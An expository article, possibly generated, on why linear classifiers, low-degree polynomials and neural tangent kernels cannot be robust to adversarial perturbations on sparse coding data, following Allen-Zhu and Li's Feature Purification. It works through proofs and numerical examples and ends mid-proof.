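# Limits of linear classifiers and neural tangent kernels against adversarial perturbations

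## Adversarial perturbations, robust error and the models compared

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. The usual examples are images. In one from Microsoft Research, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda with 82% confidence. When a faint multicoloured pattern is added, the photograph still looks the same, but the network labels it "papillon dog" with more than 99% confidence.

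Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they always found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a model's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet about half of the answers were still right, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

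Researchers have disagreed about whether the complexity of deep networks makes them vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Some think it does, because a very complicated function can fit the data and still change sharply close to each data point. Others think complexity is necessary, because only a complicated function can be robust. Part of this dispute can be studied through proofs, by fixing the data, the size of the perturbation and a class of models, and asking whether the class contains any robust function. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did this for a kind of sparse data in *Feature Purification* (2020). They showed that several simple classes contain no robust function for such data, while a two-layer neural network can be robust.

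### The size of a perturbation, and two kinds of error

An input is a list x of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, and the model receives x + δ. The size of δ is commonly measured by its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry in absolute value. For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the ℓ2 norm is 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. The two norms can differ much more in high dimension. If d is 10,000 and every entry of δ is 0.01 or −0.01, the ℓ2 norm is 1 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.01.

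The radius τ is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation δ. A value of τ is hard to interpret without its norm, because the same δ can be √d times larger in one norm than in another.

Suppose now that each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and that the model computes a number f(x) whose sign is its answer. Then

clean error = Pr[ sign f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ τ gives sign f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

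where the probability is over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution. The attacker chooses δ after seeing the input, the label and the whole model. The choice δ = 0 is always available, so robust error is never below clean error. The definition also keeps the original label y for the perturbed input, which makes sense only while τ is too small to change what the input really is.

Running an attack gives only a lower bound on robust error, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a single digit-recognition network at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. It classified 95.6% of inputs correctly under a one-step attack, and 89.3% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. A proof of robustness has to cover every δ within the radius, including those that no known attack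 would find.

### The fast gradient method and adversarial training

The simplest attack uses calculus. Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is bad. For small δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus the inner product of δ with the gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the input. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes the δ that makes this inner product as large as the radius allows:

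δ = τ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ (ℓ2 norm), or δ = τ · sign(∇L) (ℓ∞ norm).

The ℓ∞ version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. One of their test cases was a logistic regression, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. At radius 0.25 the attack raised the error to 99%. FGM is the strongest possible attack on such a model because the first-order approximation of a linear model's output is exact. For a neural network, FGM only approximates the strongest attack, and stronger attacks repeat it in many small steps, returning to the allowed region after each one. This repeated version is usually called projected gradient descent.

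Clean training fits a model to the original inputs. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. At each round the algorithm takes some training examples, perturbs them so as to fool the model in its current state, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs, with the original labels. In the next round it attacks the updated model afresh. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

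minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(θ; x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over ‖δ‖ ≤ τ.

The attack approximates the inner maximum and the weight update works on the outer minimum.

For one type of network, Goodfellow and colleagues report that the procedure reduced error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained against the one-step attack overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. It is therefore unclear whether training with FGM could ever protect a network against all perturbations.

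### From linear classifiers to learned features

A linear classifier computes f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the input's entries plus a constant. A perturbation δ changes the output by ⟨w, δ⟩. If the perturbation's size is limited to τ, the largest possible change is τ‖w‖₂ when size is measured in the ℓ2 norm, and τ times the sum of the absolute weights when it is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The classifier stays correct on x under every allowed perturbation only if y·f(x) is larger than that amount.

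If d = 10,000 and every weight is 0.01, then w has length 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.01 can shift the output by 0.01 × 100 = 1, where 100 is the sum of the weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples in general arise this way, from many tiny changes that add up because each is aligned with a weight. Scaling the weights down does not help, because it shrinks f(x) and the attacker's shift by the same factor. A linear function also cannot level off near the data points to absorb small changes, since its slope is the same everywhere.

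A polynomial of degree q is a sum of products of at most q input entries, each product with its own coefficient, and it can be curved when q is at least 2. For example, a polynomial of degree 2 can contain terms such as x₁x₂ or x₁². With d input entries, a polynomial of degree q has on the order of d^q coefficients. "Constant degree" means that q stays fixed as d grows.

Kernel models generalise linear models by replacing the input x with features φ(x), a list of functions of the input chosen before training. The model is f(x) = ⟨b, φ(x)⟩, and training changes only the coefficients b. The features can be arbitrarily non-linear, and there can be infinitely many of them. The name comes from the kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which measures how similar two inputs are. The fitted model is a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training inputs, so it can be computed without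 writing out the features. Constant-degree polynomials also have this form, with products of input entries as the features.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) defined in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, takes its features from a neural network. Let θ₀ be the network's random starting weights and b the change that training makes to them. To first order,

f(x; θ₀ + b) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θⱼ.

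The right-hand side is the NTK model. Its features are the derivatives, one for each weight in the network. They depend only on the input and the starting weights, so they stay fixed during training. The bⱼ are their trainable coefficients.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work this out for a network with one hidden layer, where neuron i computes σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) for some fixed function σ. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Linearising in the weights wᵢ therefore gives each neuron a linear function of the input, which training can adjust freely, multiplied by a factor of 1 or 0. The random initial weights determine which inputs get a factor of 1, and training doesn't change this.

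In an ordinary network, unlike in the NTK model, training changes wᵢ and therefore which inputs the neuron responds to. The neuron may end up aligned with a direction that matters in the data. This is called feature learning. The NTK model has as many trainable parameters as the network it comes from, so the two don't differ in size.

How well the NTK model describes real training depends on the regime. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training as the network's width goes to infinity. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) traced the effect to scale. If a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, its weights barely need to move, whatever its width. They also found that image-recognition networks performed worse when pushed into this regime, so it probably doesn't explain why such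 networks work so well. They compared accuracy only on ordinary inputs, so their results don't show whether fixed features also make networks less robust to attack.

### What "whatever the training algorithm" means

A lower bound for a class of models means that, on a stated data distribution and at a stated radius and norm, every function in the class has robust error of at least some number. Training chooses a function from the class, so more data, better optimisation or adversarial training cannot bring its robust error below that number. Neither could setting the coefficients by hand with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. Because the NTK's features are random, its bound holds with high probability over the random starting weights, and then for every choice of coefficients at once. The bound applies only to the stated data distribution, radius, norm and class.

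Clean training can leave a ReLU network vulnerable even though the same network has robust weight settings. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li) points out that those settings also classify the unperturbed data correctly, so they too minimise the clean training loss. Gradient descent happens to reach other weights. This is a failure of a single training method, and a different procedure can repair it.

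Experiments alone seldom show whether a network has no robust setting of its weights or whether training failed to find one. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every input to one class, although the same networks became accurate when trained on unperturbed inputs. Either explanation is consistent with this result.

Robust learning can also be limited by data or computation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple data model in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, for any algorithm and any family of models. Enough data removes that obstacle. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes tasks where a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but finding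 it is computationally intractable for a broad class of algorithms. A lower bound on the robust error of a model class is a more basic obstacle than either, because it means that no classifier in the class is robust.

Bounds of this kind usually describe what happens as the dimension d grows. A quantity is O(g) if it is at most a constant times g, and Θ(g) if it is also at least some other positive constant times g. The term o(1) means any quantity that shrinks to zero as d grows, so "robust error at least 1/2 − o(1)" means that, in high dimension, the model does hardly better under attack than a coin toss. For d = 10,000, d^0.5 is 100 and d^−0.5 is 0.01. In the linear example above, with evenly spread weights of Euclidean length 1, an ℓ∞ radius of only d^−0.5 is enough to shift the output by 1. "Polynomial width" means that the number of neurons is at most d^C for some fixed C. This notation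 does not specify how large d must be before a statement takes effect, and the required d can be very large. For example, 1/log d is o(1) but is still about 0.11 at d = 10,000.

### The three claims of *Feature Purification*

Allen-Zhu and Li released their paper in May 2020. The conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2021), is on pages 977–988 of the proceedings of FOCS 2021, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. IEEE (2022) lists the meeting as an online event held on 7–10 February 2022. Records that place it in Denver give the location planned before the pandemic.

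The paper's data follow a sparse coding model, in which each input is the sum of a few of many hidden directions, plus noise. The first claim is that a two-layer ReLU network trained from random weights by gradient descent on unperturbed data reaches almost perfect clean accuracy, but small perturbations fool it on almost every input.

According to the second claim, adversarial training then makes the same network robust. Training against FGM is enough for the network to withstand every perturbation of the same radius, including those that FGM would never produce.

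The third claim, a lower bound, is that linear classifiers, constant-degree polynomials and the NTK of this same network, at polynomial width, cannot be robust to perturbations of that radius, whatever algorithm trains them. A linear classifier can still do very well on the unperturbed data, in some cases with 100% accuracy, so its clean error does not reveal this vulnerability.

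## Sparse data on which linear classifiers fail and a threshold succeeds

The lower bound in *Feature Purification* holds for data from a sparse coding model, in which the label depends on which hidden directions are present in the input and on their signs. On such data, a perturbation far shorter than the input can make any linear classifier fail. Setting small coordinates to zero before classifying removes most of this weakness.

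### The sparse coding model

In the sparse coding model, an input is

x = Mz + ξ.

M is a d × d unitary matrix whose columns M₁, …, M_d are the hidden directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The vector z holds one coefficient for each hidden direction, and ξ is noise. Without noise, zᵢ = ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩, so anyone who knows M can recover z from x. The noise is zero below unless stated otherwise.

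*Feature Purification* makes these assumptions about z:

- The coefficients are independent, and each is as likely to equal a given value as its negative.
- Each coefficient is either zero or between 1/√k and 1 in absolute value.
- The average of zᵢ² is Θ(1/d), so the average squared length of z is Θ(1).
- The probability that |zᵢ| = 1 is at least a constant times 1/d, and the probability that |zᵢ| is of order 1/√k is at least a constant times k/d.

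The parameter k is at most d^0.499. With high probability, Θ(k) directions are active, meaning they have a non-zero coefficient. The number can't be much larger, because each active direction adds at least 1/k to a squared length that averages Θ(1).

A typical input therefore has about k coefficients near the minimum size and perhaps a few of size 1. The small coefficients together contribute about as much to the squared length as the large ones, since k × (1/√k)² = 1. Coefficients can also have sizes in between. For example, a coefficient may have size k^−0.314 with probability k^0.628/d, which again adds 1/d to the average of zᵢ².

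The label is y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩), where every entry of w* is Θ(1) in absolute value, so all the hidden directions matter about equally. The input's margin, |⟨w*, z⟩|, is typically of constant size. By the Littlewood–Offord bound, a classical result on sums of random signs, the margin is below t with probability at most O(t + 1/√k).

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used models of this kind to explain the simple cells of the visual cortex, each of which responds to a localised pattern with a particular orientation. They argued in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) that these cells fit a strategy of representing natural images through sparse activity. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* describes the underlying model, in which a monochrome image is a sum of basis functions, each multiplied by a coefficient that varies between images. When Olshausen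 and Field fitted the model to natural images, the basis functions closely resembled the patterns to which simple cells respond.

For text, the evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) wrote each vector as a sum of a few directions plus an error term. The directions came from a shared set of about 2,000, which they called "atoms of discourse". The vector for "tie", for instance, combines its senses as clothing, a drawn match and a physical act. Their experiments suggested that the topic at a typical point in a text combines only three or four atoms. For images, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) fitted sparse dictionaries to the internal activations of image-recognition networks.

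The model in *Feature Purification* is simpler than any of these. In work on images, a coefficient is called "sparse" if it is very small or very large more often than a Gaussian variable would be. In this model, coefficients take no values between 0 and 1/√k, and the threshold below relies on that gap. Olshausen and Field were particularly interested in overcomplete dictionaries, which have more directions than the input has dimensions, but M has exactly d directions, all orthogonal. Allen-Zhu and Li write that their results extend to fewer than d directions and to directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

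### Why every linear classifier fails

In terms of the hidden coefficients, a linear classifier f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b is

f = ⟨u, z⟩ + b, with u = Mᵀw.

The entry uᵢ is the weight that the classifier puts on hidden direction i, and ‖u‖₂ = ‖w‖₂ because M preserves length. An attacker with ℓ2 radius τ can shift the output by τ‖u‖₂, so the answer flips once τ exceeds |f(x)|/‖u‖₂.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, 2025) derives exact safe radii of this type for linear classifiers applied to the output of a sparse projection. The radius grows as the relevant norm of the combined weights shrinks, so a projection that lowers this norm while keeping most of the signal makes the classifier more robust. On the sparse coding data, no choice of u makes the classifier robust enough, because |f(x)| is usually small compared with ‖u‖₂.

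Consider first a classifier with b = 0. The coefficients zᵢ are independent and average zero, so the cross terms drop out when ⟨u, z⟩ is squared and averaged:

E[⟨u, z⟩²] = Σᵢ uᵢ² E[zᵢ²] ≤ C²‖u‖₂²/d

for some constant C. The output thus has a standard deviation of at most C‖u‖₂/√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, it exceeds t times this amount on at most a fraction 1/t² of inputs. All the other inputs lie within tC/√d of the decision boundary. With t = 10, that is 99% of inputs within 10C/√d. An attacker whose radius is slightly larger than this can make the classifier wrong on all of them.

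An intercept b can move the boundary away from the inputs, but only at the cost of clean accuracy. There are two cases.

- If |b| is at most tC‖u‖₂/√d, then |f(x)| is at most twice that amount on all but 1/t² of inputs. An attacker with a radius just above 2tC/√d succeeds on all of these.
- If |b| is larger, then b outweighs ⟨u, z⟩ on all but 1/t² of inputs, and the classifier gives nearly all of them the same answer. But z and −z are equally likely and have opposite labels, apart from ties where ⟨w*, z⟩ = 0. Ties have probability O(1/√k). So about half the answers are wrong before any attack.

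Every linear classifier therefore has robust error at least 1/2 − 1/t² − O(1/√k) at ℓ2 radius slightly above 2tC/√d. This bound is 1/2 − o(1) if t and k grow with d. The inputs have length about 1, so a perturbation only slightly longer than 1/√d is very small relative to them.

For the classifier that uses the true weights w*, *Feature Purification* gives an explicit attack:

δ = −c · y · Mw* / ‖w*‖₂²

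where c is a large constant. This shifts the output by exactly c against the label. Its length is c/‖w*‖₂, which is of order 1/√d. Along each hidden direction the change is only of order 1/d, far below the minimum size 1/√k of an active coefficient, but the classifier adds up d of these changes. The same direction works for every input, apart from the sign y.

The bound also holds for ℓ∞, since the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ2 norm. But the ℓ∞ radius needed to defeat the classifier can be much smaller than the bound. If M is the identity matrix, so that the hidden directions are the input's coordinates, an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/d is enough to defeat the classifier with weights w*.

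### A classifier that discards small coefficients

The linear classifier is weak mainly because it counts the inactive directions, which carry no information about a noiseless input. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it with

g(x) = Σᵢ w*ᵢ · ⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ · 1[ |⟨Mᵢ, x⟩| ≥ 1/(2√k) ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The threshold is half the smallest possible size of an active coefficient. On noiseless inputs every active coefficient passes and every inactive one is already zero, so g(x) = ⟨w*, z⟩ and the answer is always correct.

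Now let an attacker add δ, and write εᵢ = ⟨Mᵢ, δ⟩ for the change to coefficient i. If ‖δ‖₂ ≤ τ, then no εᵢ is larger than τ. As long as τ is below 1/(2√k), inactive coefficients stay below the threshold and active ones stay above it. The attacker can therefore affect the output only through the active directions:

g(x + δ) = ⟨w*, z⟩ + Σ w*ᵢεᵢ, summing over active i.

This sum has O(k) terms, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by O(√k · τ), which is o(1) when τ is o(1/√k). The Littlewood–Offord bound implies that the margin is larger than this on almost every input, so the robust error is O(√k · τ + 1/√k), which tends to zero as k grows.

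Suppose again that M is the identity, now with an ℓ∞ attacker. Each of the O(k) active coefficients can change by τ, so the output changes by at most O(kτ), and the classifier tolerates any radius that is o(1/k). Since k ≤ d^0.499, 1/k is larger than 1/√d. The threshold therefore also tolerates larger ℓ∞ perturbations than any linear classifier, although when k is at its maximum this argument gives an advantage of only a factor of d^0.001. For a general M, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size τ can change a hidden coefficient by τ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Mᵢ, and that sum can be as large as √d. For their ℓ∞ results, Allen-Zhu and Li assume that such sums grow more slowly than any fixed power of d.

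In ℓ2, the gap is between radii of roughly 1/√d and 1/√k. *Feature Purification* often uses k = d^0.36 as its main example, which makes the radii d^−0.5 and d^−0.18.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used much the same idea. Its defence keeps the K largest of an input's N coefficients in a suitable basis, sets the rest to zero, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The paper proves that, for random weights, this multiplies the effect of an ℓ∞ attack by about K/N if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. If the attacker does know, the factor is K/N times a power of log N, provided the basis vectors are localised. Both results require the smallest true coefficient to be large enough that the attack cannot change which coefficients are kept.

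Another test of the filter used handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values from −1 to 1. At ℓ∞ radius 0.25, the attack reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. When the filter kept only 2% of the wavelet coefficients, accuracy fell by about 1% if the attacker was unaware of the filter and about 4% if the attacker allowed for it. These figures cover only two attacks.

### A worked example

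Let d = 10,000 and k = 25, and let M be the identity. Suppose that exactly 25 entries of each input are non-zero, each equal to 0.2 or −0.2, and that every entry of w* is 1 or −1. This simplifies the full model by giving all the non-zero entries the same size.

If 15 of an input's active entries favour the correct label and 10 favour the other, the margin is 15 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.2 = 1. This is a typical value because ⟨w*, z⟩ has a standard deviation of 1 when the signs are random. The input's length is also 1.

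The linear classifier ⟨w*, x⟩ has ‖w*‖₂ = 100, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1/100 = 0.01 is enough to flip its answer. The absolute weights sum to 10,000, so an ℓ∞ size of 0.0001 is also enough. Changing every entry of x by 0.0001 in the harmful direction gives a perturbation with both sizes. The 9,975 entries that were zero produce 99.75% of the shift in the output.

With a threshold of 0.1, an ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.1 cannot raise a zero entry to the threshold or push an active entry below it. It can change the output only by shifting the 25 active entries, and the change is less than √25 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is not enough to overcome a margin of 1. A perturbation of exactly 0.1 could just raise one zero entry to the threshold, but that would leave nothing for the other entries and change the output by only 0.1. The classifier is therefore robust to perturbations up to at least 0.1,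 ten times the size that defeats the linear classifier. The smallest successful attack has length about 0.19. It pushes two of the helpful entries just below the threshold and shifts the other 23 active entries by about 0.026 each.

In ℓ∞, the attacker can change all 25 active entries by τ and shift the output by 25τ. The answer stays the same for any τ below 0.04, which is d/k = 400 times the linear classifier's limit.

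When the signs are random, they split 13 to 12 in about 31% of inputs, which leaves a margin of only 0.2. For these inputs, the ℓ∞ limit on perturbations is 0.00002 for the linear classifier and 0.008 with the threshold, which is still 400 times as large.

### What noise does to the linear classifier

The linear classifier has so far been perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs, but with enough noise it loses this accuracy too. The noise in *Feature Purification* has two parts, ξ = ξ′ + Mξ″. The first, ξ′, is Gaussian with variance σₓ²/d in every coordinate. Its length is about σₓ, which may be any constant, so the noise can be several times longer than the signal. The second part comes from "spike" noise ξ″, whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero, variance O(σₓ²/d) and size at most k^−0.501. A spike can therefore be almost as large as the smallest active coefficient, which is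 k^−0.5.

For a linear classifier with hidden weights u, the Gaussian part adds noise with standard deviation σₓ‖u‖₂/√d to the output. The signal ⟨u, z⟩ has a standard deviation of order ‖u‖₂/√d. Both scale with ‖u‖₂, so no choice of weights improves the signal-to-noise ratio. When σₓ is large, the distribution of the output barely depends on z. The clean error of every linear classifier is then at least 1/2 − O(1/σₓ) − O(1/√k), whatever its intercept.

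The threshold removes most of this noise because the noise is spread over all d directions. Each hidden coefficient receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₓ/√d, which is far below the threshold of 1/(2√k) when d is large. Spikes of size k^−0.501 also fall below the threshold, but only when k exceeds 2^1000.

In the numerical example, suppose σₓ = 2 and there are no spikes. Each entry then has noise with standard deviation 0.02, and the noise vector is about twice as long as the signal. The linear classifier's output has noise with standard deviation 2, so the classifier gets an input with margin 1 wrong about 31% of the time, even without an attacker. A threshold of 0.1 removes every zero entry whose noise is within five standard deviations. The chance that at least one of the 9,975 zero entries exceeds the threshold is about 0.6%, and a single one would change the output by only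 about 0.1. Noise on the 25 active entries adds a standard deviation of 0.1 to the output, so the thresholded classifier's errors on such an input are extremely rare.

The lower bounds in *Feature Purification* don't depend on any of this, since they hold even with ξ = 0.

### Whether any classifier could do better

Allen-Zhu and Li call the ℓ2 radius of order 1/√k information-theoretically optimal, meaning that no classifier could withstand substantially larger perturbations. They don't prove this, and it is true only if the sizes of the active coefficients vary enough.

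*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the standard argument for such limits. If two inputs with different labels can be perturbed into the same point, any classifier fails on at least one of them, because it assigns that point a single label. If many typical inputs can be paired in this way, every classifier has substantial robust error.

Suppose the small coefficients vary smoothly between 1/√k and 2/√k. An input with margin A changes label if each of its roughly k small coefficients moves against the label by a little more than A/k, up to a constant factor. Coefficients close to either end of the range can move less and the rest slightly more. The total shift has ℓ2 length of order √k × A/k = A/√k. Each coefficient moves by only a fraction of order A/√k of its own size, so for typical inputs the probability density changes by only a constant factor.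 A constant share of inputs can therefore be matched with inputs of the opposite label at this distance. This means no classifier can achieve robust error o(1) at a radius that is a suitable constant times 1/√k.

This pairing is impossible if the sizes don't vary. The model's assumptions allow every active coefficient to be exactly 1/√k or 1 in absolute value. A classifier could then round each coefficient to the nearest permitted value before adding them up, so an attacker must move a coefficient by at least 1/(2√k) to corrupt it. The smallest move that corrupts a coefficient of size 1/√k changes the output by only O(1/√k), so reversing a constant margin takes on the order of √k corrupted coefficients. The ℓ2 norm of that perturbation is of order k^(1/4) × 1/√k = k^(−1/4), which is much larger than 1/√k.

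Rounding also helps in the numerical example, where the permitted values are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. It undoes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.1, compared with a limit of 0.04 for the threshold. The ℓ2 limit rises from about 0.19 to 0.22, because the attacker must change the total by five steps of 0.2, each of which takes a perturbation of at least 0.1. So the claim of optimality needs an extra condition on the data, but the linear classifier is much less robust either way.

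### Building the threshold from ReLUs

A two-layer network can discard small coefficients with a pair of ReLUs for each hidden direction:

f(x) = Σᵢ w*ᵢ [ ReLU(⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ − β) − ReLU(−⟨Mᵢ, x⟩ − β) ]

The bias β sets the threshold. If a coefficient v lies between −β and β, both ReLUs output zero. If v is above β, the pair outputs v − β, and if v is below −β, it outputs v + β. *Feature Purification* presents this form, with β ≈ 1/(2√k), as the kind of robust function a network should learn.

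It differs slightly from g because each pair subtracts β from the size of every coefficient that passes. In the numerical example with β = 0.1, each active entry contributes 0.1 instead of 0.2. The margin falls from 1 to 0.5, so the ℓ∞ limit falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The answer on the unperturbed input is still right, because all the active entries shrink by the same proportion.

When sizes vary, the subtraction can also cause errors on clean inputs. With β = 1/(2√k), a coefficient of size 1 loses little of its value, while one of size 1/√k loses half. Over about k active coefficients with random signs, the subtracted amounts sum to order β√k, which for this β is a constant comparable to the margin. The training procedure that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse uses a smaller final bias, k^−0.5001, so the discrepancy is of order k^−0.0001. This vanishes as k grows, but it is below one half only when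 k exceeds 2^10,000.

A slightly larger network avoids the problem. For positive v, use

2·ReLU(v − β) − ReLU(v − 2β), with β = 1/(4√k),

and add the mirror image for negative v. The result is zero up to β, rises with slope 2 between β and 2β, and equals v from there on. A network with four ReLUs per hidden direction therefore computes ⟨w*, z⟩ exactly on noiseless data and withstands perturbations of the same order as g does. In the numerical example it restores the ℓ∞ limit of 0.04. Robust weights for a two-layer network certainly exist, then, although this doesn't show that training would find them.

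### Why a low-degree polynomial cannot copy the threshold

Suppose we replace the threshold with a polynomial p of degree q, applied to each hidden coefficient v separately. Like the threshold, a polynomial can be flat near zero and steeper further out. To do the same job, p(v) should be close to zero for small v, so that tiny changes don't add up, and close to v for active coefficients, so that each one has the right influence on the label.

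The Markov brothers' inequality limits how sharply such a polynomial can bend. Andrey Markov proved that if |p| is at most B on the interval from −1 to 1, then the slope of p there is at most q²B. His brother Vladimir extended the result to higher derivatives. For the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, the limit is q²(q² − 1)B/3.

Computer scientists often use the inequality to show that a polynomial must have high degree. For example, *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) considers polynomials that approximate e^(−x) on an interval. The approximation has to fall steeply somewhere, and a derivative that large requires a high degree.

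With the threshold, the slope itself is modest but has to change quickly. Let h = 1/(2√k), and suppose for simplicity that p matches the threshold function exactly at three points, so that p(0) = 0, p(h) = 0 and p(2h) = 2h. (Here h is still on the discarded side.) By the mean value theorem, the slope is 0 somewhere between 0 and h, and 2 somewhere between h and 2h. It has changed by 2 over a distance of at most 2h, so the second derivative is at least 1/h = 2√k at some point. Since p(v) should stay close to v for coefficients as large as 1, B is about 1. The inequality then requires

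q²(q² − 1)/3 ≥ 2√k, roughly.

So q must grow at least as fast as k^(1/8), and small errors in the match change only the constants. The bound can be sharpened because the bend is in the middle of the interval. *Dual Lower Bounds for Approximate Degree and Markov-Bernstein Inequalities* (2013) gives the Markov–Bernstein inequality, which limits the slope at a point v to qB/√(1 − v²), or about qB near zero. Applying it twice shows that q must grow at least as fast as k^(1/4). Either way, no fixed degree is enough once k is large. The restriction is weak for small k, since k^(1/4) is only about 2.2 when k = 25.

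This argument requires the active coefficients to vary in size, because p has to be close to v over a whole range. If they all have the same size, a cubic works quite well. In the numerical example, the classifier Σᵢ w*ᵢxᵢ³ labels every unperturbed input correctly, since cubing shrinks all the active entries equally. Cubing also makes tiny changes to the zero entries almost vanish. On the input with margin 1, this classifier withstands perturbations of ℓ∞ size up to about 0.01, a hundred times the linear classifier's limit.

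When the entries vary in size, the cubic distorts the label. An entry of size 1 should count five times as much as an entry of size 0.2, but after cubing it counts 125 times as much. *Feature Purification* discusses the same cubic as a possible way to suppress noise and rejects it because of this distortion. A suitable polynomial has to be nearly linear for large coefficients, and the Markov brothers' inequality implies that a low-degree polynomial with this property is nearly linear for small coefficients too.

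A general polynomial can also include products of different coefficients, and an argument about one variable at a time doesn't cover these. The formal bound for constant-degree polynomials instead follows from the bound for the neural tangent kernel.

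## The proof that the neural tangent kernel fails

The features of the neural tangent kernel mix all the input's entries, so the proof cannot treat one hidden coefficient at a time. Instead, it compares many inputs at once. The method is easiest to follow for linear functions, and with small changes it also covers constant-degree polynomials.

Let M be the identity and let the data have no noise. Gaussian weights have the same distribution in every orthonormal basis, so a different M changes only the conversion between ℓ∞ sizes in the input and ℓ∞ sizes in the hidden coefficients.

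### The NTK function and the theorem

Apart from a small random smoothing of the activations, the network in *Feature Purification* is

f(x) = Σᵢ [ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ) ]

where i runs over m neurons. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is x if |⟨wᵢ, x⟩| is above the threshold bᵢ and zero if it is below. Linearising in the weights therefore gives the functions

p(x) = Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ · ( 1[⟨wᵢ, x⟩ ≥ bᵢ] + 1[−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ ≥ bᵢ] ).

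Training adjusts only the vectors vᵢ. The bracket is a fixed gate, equal to 1 when |⟨wᵢ, x⟩| is at least bᵢ and 0 otherwise.

The paper's Definition 5.5 has a minus sign between the two indicators, which must be a misprint. With a minus sign, p(−x) would equal p(x). Since x and −x have opposite labels, every such function would misclassify half of the unperturbed data, and the theorem would be trivial. Differentiating the network gives a plus sign, which is also the sign in the gradient formula in Section 6.2 of the paper.

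The main text states the lower bound as Theorem 5.6, and the appendix gives the formal version as Theorem G.1. For every constant C there is a constant c₆ > 0 with the following property. Let the wᵢ be independent Gaussian vectors, let m be at most d^C, and let k lie between d^(c₆/100) and d^(0.5 − c₆/100). Then, with high probability over the wᵢ, every choice of the vectors vᵢ gives

robust error ≥ (1 − o(1))/2 at ℓ∞ radius τ = d^(−c₆).

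Theorem 5.6 gives k = 1/d^(c₆), which must be a misprint for k = d^(c₆), because k is the typical number of active directions and cannot be below 1.

The vᵢ may depend on the wᵢ, and together they have md free coefficients, which can be far more than the number of entries in the input. Most of the proof is spent showing that this freedom doesn't help.

### The same argument for linear functions

The ℓ2 bound for linear classifiers compared the attacker's shift with the standard deviation of the output. For a linear classifier f(x) = ⟨u, x⟩ + b and an ℓ∞ attacker, the argument instead compares the shift with the combined effect of q inputs with disjoint supports, meaning that no coordinate is active in more than one of them.

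Such inputs are easy to generate. Each coordinate is active with probability O(k/d), so if q is a small enough multiple of d/k, it is active in fewer than one of the q inputs on average. One can therefore decide at random, separately for each coordinate, whether any of the q inputs has it active and, if so, which one. Each input by itself then follows the data distribution exactly, although the q inputs are not independent.

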